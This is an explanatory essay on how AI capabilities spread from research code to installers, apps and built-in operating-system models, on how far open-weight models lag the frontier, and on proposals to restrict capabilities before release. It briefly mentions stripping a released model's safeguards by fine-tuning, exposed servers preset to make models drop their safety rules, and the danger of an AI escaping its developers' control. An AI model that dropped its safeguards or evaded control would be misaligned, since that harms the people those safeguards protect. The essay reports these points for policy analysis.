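# The spread of AI into ordinary software, and whether it makes AI harder to govern

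## How AI moves from research code to a service running in the background

A *capability* is something an AI system can do, such as write fluent text or find flaws in software. A new capability usually starts with a few specialists, and researchers publish code that other researchers can run. It later becomes available as a program anyone can install, then as an app, and sometimes as a function inside software that people already own and hardly think of as AI. This spread to more people is called *diffusion*. Each wave of tools offering the capability is a *generation*, usually cheaper or easier to use than the last.

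The spread of AI complicates regulation because a government needs someone to enforce its rules on. While only a few laboratories have a capability, a government can license, inspect or fine them. If each generation of tools is easier to use, it becomes less clear whom a government can restrain. A *control point* is any person, company or object through which a government can enforce a rule, and control points change as a capability spreads.

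Much of the law written for advanced AI applies at the training stage. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the European Union's AI Act, a since-revoked American executive order and Britain's emerging code of practice. All three base their duties on the amount of computation a developer uses to train a model (more than 10^25 arithmetical operations in the EU's case), and none imposes duties on running the model afterwards. Ansari points out that developers can now fit abilities that once needed a data centre into models small enough for consumer hardware, which changes where a regulator would have to intervene.

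### Weights, and the machines that run them

A trained language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called *model weights* or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the model gives useful output, and they are then stored in an ordinary file. To run the model, a program loads the file into memory and does arithmetic on the weights and the user's text, producing a reply a fragment at a time. This process is called inference. Anyone with the file and a big enough computer can do it, while everyone else has to rely on somebody who has both.

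A *hosted model* runs on its provider's computers, and people use it over the internet, as they do with ChatGPT. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, copy, alter and run. A *local model* runs on the user's own device. "Open-weight" and "local" describe different things, though people often treat them as the same. A company can rent out an open-weight model from its own data centre, and Google's Gemini Nano runs on the user's laptop, but Google chooses, installs and replaces it.

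Control over the use of a model depends a good deal on where its file is kept. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) explains that the provider of a hosted model can identify its users, limit how much they use it and block them at any time. A person who runs a model at home does so unobserved, and a developer cannot take back published weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) adds that users can get round a released model's built-in safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on examples they choose.

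People who can download a model may still be unable to run it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorted AI systems into six levels by what the developer gives out: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based, downloadable and fully open. The 2025 paper argues that this scale misses much of what decides who benefits and who can do harm. Its best example is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Anybody could download the model, but running it took at least eight specialist Nvidia chips, even with the weights compressed to half their original size. At about $25,000 each, eight chips would cost about $200,000.

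### Five forms of one capability

It helps, then, to sort by what the user has to bring, and to ask separately who keeps a hand on the thing afterwards.

| Form | Skill | Money and hardware | Who can change or withdraw it | Who knows it is there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research code | Programming, and patience with other people's code | Often specialist chips | The developer, until the files go out; then whoever holds each copy | The user, and the developer if it vets applicants |
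| Packaged installer | Following instructions, typing a command | A good home computer; the software is often free | Whoever holds each copy; the installer's maker controls only new downloads and versions | The user, and perhaps nobody else |
| Application | Using an app | A phone or computer; sometimes a fee | The app's maker, through updates; an app store, by removing it from sale | The user, the maker and the store |
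| Hosted service | Typing a request | Any connected device; free within limits, then a subscription or a charge per use | The provider, for all users at once | The user, and the provider, which can log requests |
| Background service | None | A fairly recent computer; no separate charge | The software vendor, through automatic updates; sometimes the user or an employer can switch it off | The vendor; the user may not |

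Real products can fit more than one row. An application may include a local model or send every request to a hosted one, in which case the application's developer and the model's host can each shut it off. Still, the skill needed falls more or less steadily from the top row to the bottom. Control is lost at the installer row and regained by the last two, where one company holds it.

### From a leaked file to a laptop

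Language models on personal computers have passed through all five forms since early 2023, mostly for harmless purposes like summarising documents.

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered a family of models called LLaMA to researchers who requested access and agreed to a noncommercial licence. Meta said it would approve researchers case by case, CyberScoop reported. The need for Meta's permission, and for the Nvidia chips that Meta's code required, therefore kept the public out.

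The permission lasted a week before somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Other users put copies on sites including GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta sent takedown requests, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. By June, two US senators had written to Meta's chief executive that the model was "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight", as quoted by Senator Josh Hawley's office in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (2023).

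The hardware barrier fell almost as quickly. In March 2023 Georgi Gerganov, a developer in Bulgaria, released llama.cpp, a program that ran LLaMA on an ordinary MacBook. Gerganov described it as "hacked in an evening" and admitted having no idea whether it worked correctly. It did work, and the programmer Simon Willison ran the smallest LLaMA on a laptop on the night of 10 March and a larger one the next morning. Willison (2026) credits Gerganov's program with starting the movement towards local models.

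What made this possible was compression, and the arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. A computer stores each weight with a fixed number of bits, and eight bits make one byte. The memory a model needs, in gigabytes, is roughly its number of weights in billions, times the bits per weight, divided by eight. For a model with 30 billion weights:

- at 16 bits, 30 × 16 ÷ 8 = 60 GB
- at 4 bits, 30 × 4 ÷ 8 = 15 GB

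A model that takes up 60 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight needs something like a data-centre chip. Compressing it to four bits per weight, called *quantization*, shrinks it to 15 gigabytes, which fits on a good graphics card or a well-equipped laptop, but makes the weights less precise. Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 values and four bits only 16, so the compression program rounds every weight to one of a few levels, usually with a separate scale for each small block of weights.

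Published figures are close to this. The formula gives 3.5 GB for the smallest version of LLaMA, which has 7 billion weights, at 4 bits per weight. Willison's 4-bit file in *Running LLaMA 7B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro with llama.cpp* was 4 GB. For the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, its current open-weight family, Google lists 69.9 GB at 16 bits and 17.5 GB at 4 bits, including an extra 20% for overhead. Long conversations need additional memory. Rounding a finished model's weights can make its answers worse, so Google also publishes versions trained with rounded weights, which by its account perform almost as well as the originals.

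### From the installer to the operating system

Even with llama.cpp, a newcomer had to obtain the weights, convert them and work from a terminal. Ollama removed most of that work. When Willison (2023) wrote about it on 18 July 2023, it came with a Mac installer and downloaded Llama 2, Meta's next model, from its own library, with no account or waiting list. A user could start chatting with one command. According to Ollama's instructions, a model with 3 billion parameters needed 8 GB of memory, one with 7 billion needed 16 GB and one with 13 billion needed 32 GB. Ollama released a Windows preview in February 2024 and, according to Product Hunt's *Ollama* listing, a desktop app on 1 August 2025 for people who preferred not to use a terminal.

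A local model that is easy to install may still not work well. In March 2026 Gerganov warned that local models depend on a long chain of parts written by different people, and that what users see is "with very high probability still broken in some subtle way". Consolidation is part of the remedy. In February 2026 Gerganov's company joined Hugging Face, which already hosted many open-weight models, with the stated aim of making local models simpler for casual users.

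Meanwhile, the big software vendors had started shipping models themselves. In 2024, Microsoft announced Phi Silica, a small language model that runs on Copilot+ PCs, which are laptops with a processor dedicated to AI work. Maginative's *Microsoft Unveils Phi Silica* described it as the first state-of-the-art model of its kind to ship with Windows. Google began offering Gemini Nano in its Chrome browser the same year.

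Chrome manages its AI model in the background, with little for the user to do. Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025, revised November 2026) describes the process. When a website calls one of the browser's AI functions, for example to summarise a page, Chrome quickly tests the graphics chip. It then picks a larger version of the model (around 4 billion parameters) or a smaller one (around 2 billion), or falls back on the main processor. The download continues if the user closes the tab. After that, Chrome checks for a new version each time it starts, downloads the whole model again if there is one, and switches to it without interrupting anything. A website's code cannot check which version it is using. Chrome also deletes the model if disk space runs low or an employer's policy forbids it, and may do so in the middle of a session.

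Many people learned that Chrome stores a language model on their computers only in May 2026, when a blogger found a 4 GB file of weights on disk. Chrome had not asked before writing the file and downloaded it again after a user deleted it, according to That Privacy Guy's *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device*. In 9to5Google's *Google Chrome takes up 4GB of storage on your computer for AI* (2026), Google replied that it had offered the model since 2024, that the model powers scam detection without sending data to the cloud, and that it had begun rolling out a setting in February to remove the model for good. According to Google's revised documentation, Chrome waits for a new request before downloading a model it has purged. These sources don't establish how many people knew about the model, but its storage use was still news after Chrome, which has a very large user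 base, had carried it for up to two years.

Windows is similar. Microsoft's *KB5090933* (2026), a notice for one Phi Silica update, tells users that Windows Update will download and install it automatically. Notebookcheck's *Windows 11 ships nine AI components, you can delete one* compared Microsoft's consumer page in August 2026, which named four AI components on a Copilot+ PC, with its list of updates, which named nine. Users could remove only the image generator, and only since late July. They could, however, see which apps had recently used the local models and block them one by one, a setting few guides mention. (The legal duties that come with built-in AI are a separate matter.)

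### Copies beyond recall, and control that returns

The installer and the background service both put a model on somebody's own machine. For a regulator they are close to opposites.

Ollama, a program for installing and running AI models, normally answers only the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. For *Silent Brothers*, SentinelLABS worked with the internet-mapping company Censys to scan for exposed machines over 293 days, and found 175,108 of them in 130 countries. More than a third appeared only once, and the lasting population is about 23,000 machines. The scan misses every copy whose owner kept the default setting, which is presumably most of them. At least 201 of the exposed machines had preset instructions telling the model to drop its safety rules. Depending on the method, the researchers could not classify the network behind 16 to 19 percent of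 the machines. *Silent Brothers* concludes that no central action could shut them all down.

They also found that, although the machines were scattered, the same three model families, from Meta, Alibaba and Google, led every ranking. Of the compressed formats in use, 72 percent were 4-bit. A few companies' decisions to publish had determined what ran in thousands of homes and offices. Those companies are a control point, but only until they publish their models.

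The vendor of a background service keeps control of it after installation. Google can replace the model weights in Chrome at the next restart, and users get whatever Google sends by default. A distant company can therefore remain in charge of a model that runs on the user's own device. *DICOMPUTE* (2026), a proposal for sharing AI computing between institutions, lists ways a locally hosted model may still depend on someone abroad: the login service, the model download, the holder of the encryption keys, and the collection of usage data. If the login service shuts down, the model stops working.

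So not every capability moves through the five forms in order. Ollama started out by letting people do without hosted services and, according to NeuronFeed's *What Ollama does*, now sells a cloud service of its own. Use might also drift back to data centres because some models give better answers when they spend far more computation on each question. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) argues that if progress comes mainly from this, open-weight models will matter less. A person may have the model file but be unable to pay for the computation. The argument is plausible for the hardest tasks. It is less reassuring about a *fixed capability*, a set level of ability that stays useful however far the best models have moved on, because the computation needed to reach that level can fall, at a rate that has to be measured.

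### The mainframe comparison

People who expect AI to move onto personal devices often point to the shift from mainframes, the large shared computers of the mid-twentieth century, to PCs. In *How AI's future will echo the rise of the PC*, Ahn (2026) thinks AI is near a similar shift, in which companies will keep training the most advanced models centrally while more everyday use happens on people's own machines.

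*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) compares local AI models to PCs, which took over work from mainframes once they could do enough of it within the power limits of a desk machine, even though they were less capable. On a set of about a million real and test questions, the share that a local model could handle rose from 23.2 percent in 2023 to 71.3 percent in 2025. These were mostly single questions rather than long tasks, and on the chat questions the local models were measured against an open-weight model. The best local model in the study also needed far more memory than most laptops have, while one with 4 billion parameters handled about half the questions. Even so, a threefold rise in two years suggests that local models are becoming good enough for a lot of ordinary use.

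The parallel with early PCs fits the installer well but the background service rather badly, because it is weaker on who is in charge. Ahn hopes that personal AI will bring many differently shaped models in place of a few dominant ones, but the Ollama scan found the reverse, at least among the machines it could detect. The owner of an early PC decided when to change its software, usually by buying a disk, while the owner of a Copilot+ PC mostly learns about changes afterwards, from the update history.

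### Three answers

There are three broad answers to the question of whom a government can still restrain. The first is *nonproliferation*, restricting dangerous capabilities before they spread, since nobody can recall a published file. The second is to accept the spread and build *resilience*, society's ability to prevent, withstand and recover from harm, whoever holds the capability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) leans toward resilience for open-weight models, whose wide spread it calls "inevitable". The third is to regulate the *intermediaries*, the companies between developer and user that host models, run app stores and push updates. This approach assumes that most people will get their AI through one of these companies even when the weights are free to download.

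## How fast a capability becomes cheap enough for anyone to run

All three answers depend on how long a government has before a capability spreads, which depends largely on how fast the price of a fixed capability falls. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) formulated this question mathematically in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, adapting earlier work by Tucker and colleagues on how much data training needs.

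### One improvement, two effects

Their model gets from money to results in two steps. Let *i* be the money a developer spends on computation for training. A function *f*ₕ turns the money into a number of arithmetical operations, at whatever price chips sell for that year. A second function, *f*ₐ, turns the operations into performance *p*, and it depends on how good the training methods are. So

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

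Performance here means something researchers can measure directly, such as how often an image classifier is right. Pilz and colleagues distinguish it from capability because performance tends to improve smoothly, while a capability may appear suddenly.

Chips get cheaper and methods get better, so the same investment *i* yields higher performance *p* each year. This has two effects. The *access effect* is that the price of a fixed capability falls, so more people can afford it. For example, if a certain sum was just enough last year to train a model that could write a working attack on a piece of software, a smaller sum is enough this year. The *performance effect* is that a fixed budget buys a better model than it did last year, whether that budget is a laboratory's billion dollars or a student's thousand.

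Pilz and colleagues imagine a large laboratory, a mid-sized company and an individual, each with a constant budget. The laboratory gets a new capability first, then the company, then the individual. By the time the individual gets it, the laboratory can do things that neither of the others can.

### A worked example

The paper cites findings that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every 24 months between 2006 and 2021, and that better algorithms halved the computation needed for one image-recognition task every 9 months between 2012 and 2022. Combining the two rates gives 1/9 + 1/24 ≈ 0.153 halvings a month, so the cost of that task halves about every 6.5 months.

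Take a capability that costs $100 million to train today. After three years:

- better algorithms have had time for 36 ÷ 9 = 4 halvings, which cut the cost by a factor of 2⁴ = 16
- cheaper computation has had time for 36 ÷ 24 = 1.5 halvings, a factor of 2^1.5 ≈ 2.8
- together they cut it by a factor of about 45, to roughly $2.2 million

A laboratory that was still spending $100 million after those three years would get what would have cost $4.5 billion at the start.

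Actual prices for image recognition fit this well. Training a classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost fell by a factor of 200 in four years, halving about every 6.3 months.

These rates are old and come from sorting photographs. The paper gives one comparable case for language models. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price. That means the cost halved about every seven months, which is close to the image figure, but the estimate rests on Mosaic's own claim.

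More recent data show large falls in the computation needed to train a model of a given capability, but do not establish how fast it is falling. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, scores models on an index that combines many tests, and estimates the training computation for some of them. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150 and took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scores 148 and took about 5.8 × 10²⁴, roughly an eleventh as much. This elevenfold fall in under six months is not a reliable measure of the pace of progress, because Epoch AI marks its GPT-5 figure as speculative and the comparison also reflects differences in how the two companies train models.

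The same estimates do show a problem for laws that set thresholds based on training computation. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which is over the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, and its original version scores 126. In under three years, three Chinese open-weight models (Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7) had gone well beyond GPT-4's abilities while staying under the threshold, each scoring above 144 with less than 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

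### When somebody else pays for the training

Falling training costs alone would bring a capability to individuals rather slowly. At one halving every 6.5 months, a training cost of $100 million would take more than eight years, or a little over 15 halvings, to fall to $2,500, about the price of a top gaming graphics card.

In practice the wait is far shorter, because almost nobody trains their own model. Pilz and colleagues first assume that people can use only models they train themselves. Later in the paper they drop this assumption, noting that when a developer publishes its weights, everyone else can skip the investment in training and pay only to run the model. So when the public gets a capability depends less on the price of computation than on the most capable company willing to publish its weights, and on how far behind the frontier it does so.

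### How far open-weight models lag

The *lag* is the time between when a capability first appears at the frontier and when it becomes available in a more accessible form. Researchers measure it by taking an open-weight model's test score and finding the first closed model that scored at least as high.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of open-weight models with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and its score matched one that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day and drops when someone publishes a better open-weight model, so the result depends a good deal on the date of measurement.

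Epoch AI reports averages on its own index. Its *Open-weight models* lists its other measurements, including one for models small enough to run at home. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch AI researcher Barry used a version of the index limited to cybersecurity.

Two government bodies run their own tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack. One of these attacks requires 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and also DeepSeek V4 Pro, as reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according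 to CAISI evaluation*.

| Source and date | What it compares with closed models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open-weight models, general ability | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The same, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
| Digital Watch, on CAISI's tests of April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | About 8 months |
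| CAISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months in general ability, 4 in cyber |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, August 2025 | Models that fit on one gaming graphics card | 6 to 12 months |

All of these estimates are under a year, except the top of the last range. It is less clear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Epoch AI's average rose from three months to four, but the scores it is based on are imprecise. The best open-weight model in its May data, Kimi K2.6, scores 151.6, with an error range of 148 to 159. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, released more than eight months apart, both score within that range.

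In cybersecurity, the lag between closed and open-weight models has shortened. AISI estimated it at 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and at 4 to 7 months in July 2026. It warned then that open-weight models might not repeat the large jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April, but they did. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) finds that an open-weight model from the autumn performed about as well as a closed one from June on three new simulated networks, and that the gap has "broadly held".

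### Why the measurements disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the end date used to measure the lag. Barry's estimate of 6 to 7 months counts up to the time of writing, in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on the cyber index, between GPT-5.4 (157, from March) and GPT-5.5 (162, from April). But analysts were already discussing GLM-5.3 as an open model on 21 August. Counting to that date, the same scores give a lag of four or five months, well inside AISI's range.

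The measured lag depends at least as much on the choice of test. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about 5 months behind on AISI's short hacking tasks and 8 months behind on CAISI's general measure. On the 32-step attack, it did worse than a closed model that was 7 months older and had never been at the frontier of cyber ability. The lag seems to be longer on long tasks, although AISI treats its simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release by Raschka's count of general ability, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rates it significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking.

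A developer can also train a model on questions like those in a well-known benchmark, or on the questions themselves if they have leaked into its training data, and the model's score will rise by more than its ability does. Benchmarks that keep their questions private are harder to tune for. Across 17 benchmarks in 2026, open-weight models trailed by 4 to 6 months where the questions were public and by 8 to 10 months where they were private. On both kinds, the gap was narrowest around January 2025, when DeepSeek published its R1 model, and had widened since.

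Private tests may slightly understate how good Chinese models are, because testers who want to protect their questions often run the models through outside hosting companies, whose copies sometimes work less well than the original. The private figure is still probably the better guide to ordinary work, since real tasks don't appear in training data in advance.

All these counts start from models that testers know about, but laboratories have others. Raschka compares only publicly available models and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The full delay between a laboratory reaching a capability and the public getting it is therefore longer than the table suggests, by however many months the company holds its model back. Those extra months help defenders only if the company tells them what is coming, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it announced Claude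 Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected defenders.

### From a published file to a home computer

The best open-weight models have become far too big for a home computer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot figures reported in Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). At 4 bits per weight, it needs 2,800 × 4 ÷ 8 = 1,400 GB of memory. Nvidia's RTX 5090, the card in Epoch AI's home estimate, has 32 GB and cost under $2,500 in August 2025. Holding Kimi K3 would take 44 of these cards, which would cost about $110,000, not including the machines to put them in. Its lag of 95 days therefore applies to companies, universities and governments rather than home users.

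The best estimate of how far models that run on a single graphics card lag behind the leading ones is still Epoch AI's 6 to 12 months, which is now more than a year old. It covers models with at most about 33 billion parameters. The measured lag depends heavily on the test. One of these models, the July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3 30B, scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index of the time, just above the 52 of OpenAI's o1, which came out less than eight months earlier. But it scored 71 to o1's 75 on a set of graduate-level science questions, and it was also slightly behind on a broader exam and in users' votes. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer.

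People without such a card can still rent the big models cheaply. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task at list prices, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. List prices are what users pay, but they are a poor measure of the underlying computation because they include whatever profit a company chooses to take.

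### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

The two effects in the Pilz model create two different tasks for policymakers. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls them frontier targets and fixed-capability targets. A rule with a frontier target concerns the most capable systems in existence at any given time. A rule with a fixed-capability target aims to keep people from reaching a set level of AI capability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid.

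Governing frontier models remains manageable because the newest models keep needing enormous, conspicuous computing clusters. Toner gives the example of export controls on chips, which can't stop somebody from assembling eight graphics cards in a basement but can limit how many organisations assemble hundreds of thousands of advanced chips.

Controlling access to a fixed level of AI capability gets harder each year. Toner compares it to nuclear weapons in an imaginary world where a bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors would at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Real bombs have not become easier to make in this way, but AI capabilities have. Toner says a capability that first needs a world-class cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple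 of years later, and the measurements above suggest the gap can be shorter.

Misuse by terrorists or criminals is mostly a fixed-capability problem, since an attacker needs a model that is good enough for the task, not the most capable one available. Toner concludes that the delay before such a model becomes cheap enough for anyone to run is best used to prepare. The argument doesn't extend to the danger that an AI system escapes its developers' control. Toner treats that danger separately and is less confident that society could adapt to it.

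Recent events in cybersecurity fit the distinction closely. In April 2026 Anthropic had Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that by September an open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was also strong at this. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in the finding. Epoch AI, which has no such interest, scores GLM-5.3 at 160 on its cyber index, close to Mythos Preview's 165. The frontier rose to 171 over the same months. Closed models therefore kept their lead, but a regulator worried about automated attacks could have relied on restricted access for only about five months.

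### Whether the frontier stays with a few companies

Pilz and colleagues draw a partly reassuring conclusion from their model. The biggest spenders reach each new level of capability first, so new dangers should appear first in a few companies' AI models, where a government can require tests and step in. The researchers also expect the leaders to pull further ahead than the simple model implies. Leading developers had been doubling their spending on training computation every two years and had stopped publishing their methods. They also hire the best researchers, and some design their own chips.

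So far, only a few companies have made the most capable models. In October 2026, the five highest models that Mantell and Stewart list on the general index came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Raschka's December figures were 368 for Claude Fable 5.2, 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 323 for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model. Despite the leaders' secrecy, other companies have followed within months. Several of the closest followers are Chinese, and American or European regulators have much less power over them.

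The gravest risks stay with the leading companies only where the harm depends on being ahead. A company with the best model can use it to find and repair software flaws before others can use weaker models to exploit them, so a lead helps with defence. Pilz and colleagues concede that other fields may favour the attacker. In their example, even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker one helped to design.

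Training compute is also an unreliable guide to danger in biology. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed only about 10²⁰ operations to train, a hundred-thousandth of the EU's threshold, and Pilz and colleagues think similar tools could play a crucial role in developing bioweapons. A developer's lead can also shrink if there is a limit to how well a task can be done. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra spending barely improves results and everybody catches up. If writing a convincing fraudulent email has a similar limit, the leaders' advantage in it will disappear however much they spend. Pilz and colleagues claim only that overseeing the largest developers addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time".

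### Skill, reliability and use

The lag between two models, like a benchmark score, doesn't account for differences between the people using them. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares causing harm to climbing a ladder with some rungs missing. AI can add some of those rungs but not others. A professional hacker may need only one more, while a novice who downloads the same model may still lack several, including the knowledge to tell whether its output works.

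Test conditions are also easier than real ones. AISI allowed five attempts at each of its short tasks, and its simulated networks had no defenders watching and no penalty for setting off alarms. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of the 32-step attack and then stalled, and AISI could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underrates them slightly. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own office work, with one attempt each and no help. The leading closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, though none reliably met Epoch's standards. The open-weight models struggled even with these tasks.

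How much people use a model is a separate question from how far it lags behind the frontier. DeepSeek's R1 caused a sensation in January 2025, and by Raschka's count it was only 130 days behind. Yet Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the consultancy SemiAnalysis, say that no one used it for economically valuable work. That is surely too strong, but they contrast R1 sharply with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which they consider capable of many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's fortune. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release, only about a month less than R1. The greater difference was how far the frontier had moved in the eighteen months between them, which a lag counted in days does not measure.

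## The case for restricting capabilities before they spread

Open-weight models trail the frontier by months, so a government that wants to keep a dangerous capability out of general circulation has to act early. The argument for doing so runs roughly like this:

1. Each generation of tools with a given capability needs less skill and less money than the one before.
2. More people can therefore misuse it.
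3. A rule works only if there is somebody identifiable for a government to license, inspect or punish.
4. Nobody can recall the copies once a developer has published a model.
5. So control has to come before release.

The first premise is empirical. The evidence is strong on cost but weaker on skill, since a novice with a downloaded model may still get stuck. The second is close to arithmetic if it means only that more people *could* do harm, but whether more harm follows is a harder, empirical question. The third is mostly a point about how law works. The fourth is a technical fact about files that holds only for published weights, so the argument is about those.

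The case for restriction also assumes that the harm prevented outweighs what legitimate users lose, which is a value judgement, and that the government can enforce restrictions on every developer able to publish such a model. Much of the American debate in 2026 was about whether it can.

### Chips, weights and safeguards

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the fullest case for restricting capabilities before they spread. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect rival states to deter one another by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. Terrorists are less predictable, so the three aim to limit what terrorists can do.

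They would let most AI spread. They think anything that favours defenders over attackers should spread widely, but anything that favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe should not. They put engineered pathogens in the second group, because a cure takes much longer to develop than a virus takes to spread. They also include attacks on power and water systems, which often run old software that operators can't update without stopping the plant. They accept that frequently updated software, such as Chrome, is easier to defend.

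The first pillar Hendrycks and colleagues propose is *compute security*, which means treating high-end AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. Inspectors would visit data centres and use tamper-evident cameras to check that the declared chips were still there. They would also search satellite images for undeclared sites. A chip can work out its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from several known landmarks. That is usually enough to identify the country, so a smuggled chip could shut itself down. Chips might also need a regularly renewed cryptographic permission to keep working, and block connections to chips outside an approved list so that nobody could secretly assemble a big cluster. Hendrycks and colleagues expect these measures to reduce the number of working chips in the wrong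 hands, not to provide perfect security.

*Information security*, the second pillar, is meant to protect the weights from terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders. Companies would give access only to staff who need it, layer their defences so that one failure doesn't expose the weights, and vet employees more thoroughly, using intelligence from the government. Hendrycks and colleagues think that keeping out the most capable states is implausible, and that trying would drive away the foreign researchers American companies depend on.

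Some advocates of restriction think public release of a model may be more dangerous than theft by a rival power, because it gives everyone the weights. They therefore want an international agreement, in the spirit of the Biological Weapons Convention, against publishing any model as capable as an expert virologist.

The world may already have crossed that line. Hendrycks and colleagues reported in April 2025 that some leading models without bioweapons safeguards beat experts on many virology benchmarks. Since then, open-weight models have mostly trailed the leading models by less than a year. An open-weight model has therefore probably reached the same scores, unless developers kept the relevant material out of training. This is an inference, because the published measurements of the lag don't cover virology. Making a working virus also takes much more than a good score on a written test.

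The third pillar, *AI security*, covers models that the public uses through a provider. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and add "circuit breakers" that interrupt the model when its internal activity looks weapons-related. Each safeguard can fail, but a dangerous request has to get past all of them. Some systems withstood tens of thousands of attempts before one succeeded. Providers would also check customers' identities, so that a virologist could get fuller access and a user who kept attacking the safeguards could lose access. Government testers would try to break the safeguards, partly because much of the relevant weapons knowledge is classified.

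Although their plan is modelled on nuclear controls, Hendrycks and colleagues prefer liability to licensing for AI developers. They argue that good practice changes every year and that most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. They would presume a developer partly responsible when somebody uses its model to cause major harm. One advantage of liability is that victims can still sue a developer that has published its model's weights and lost control of the copies. But a victim would have to show which model the attacker used, and a model running on the attacker's own machine may leave no record anywhere else.

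Set against the five forms of a capability, the pillars leave a gap in the same place:

| Pillar | What it controls | Forms it reaches | Forms it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute security | High-end chips | Hosted services; research code that needs a data centre | Installers, apps and background services that run on ordinary devices |
| Information security | The file of weights | Hosted services; research code while the developer still vets applicants | Anything whose weights are public or already on users' machines |
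| AI security | What the provider lets people do | Hosted services and the apps that rely on them; background services, through updates | Research code and installers, whose users can strip out safeguards |

All three work best on a hosted service and worst on an installer, so in practice the strategy is to keep the most dangerous capabilities hosted. Compute security can somewhat restrict the use of the largest open-weight models, which are too big for a home computer, but it does almost nothing to restrict a model that fits on a laptop.

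### What fits on ten old chips

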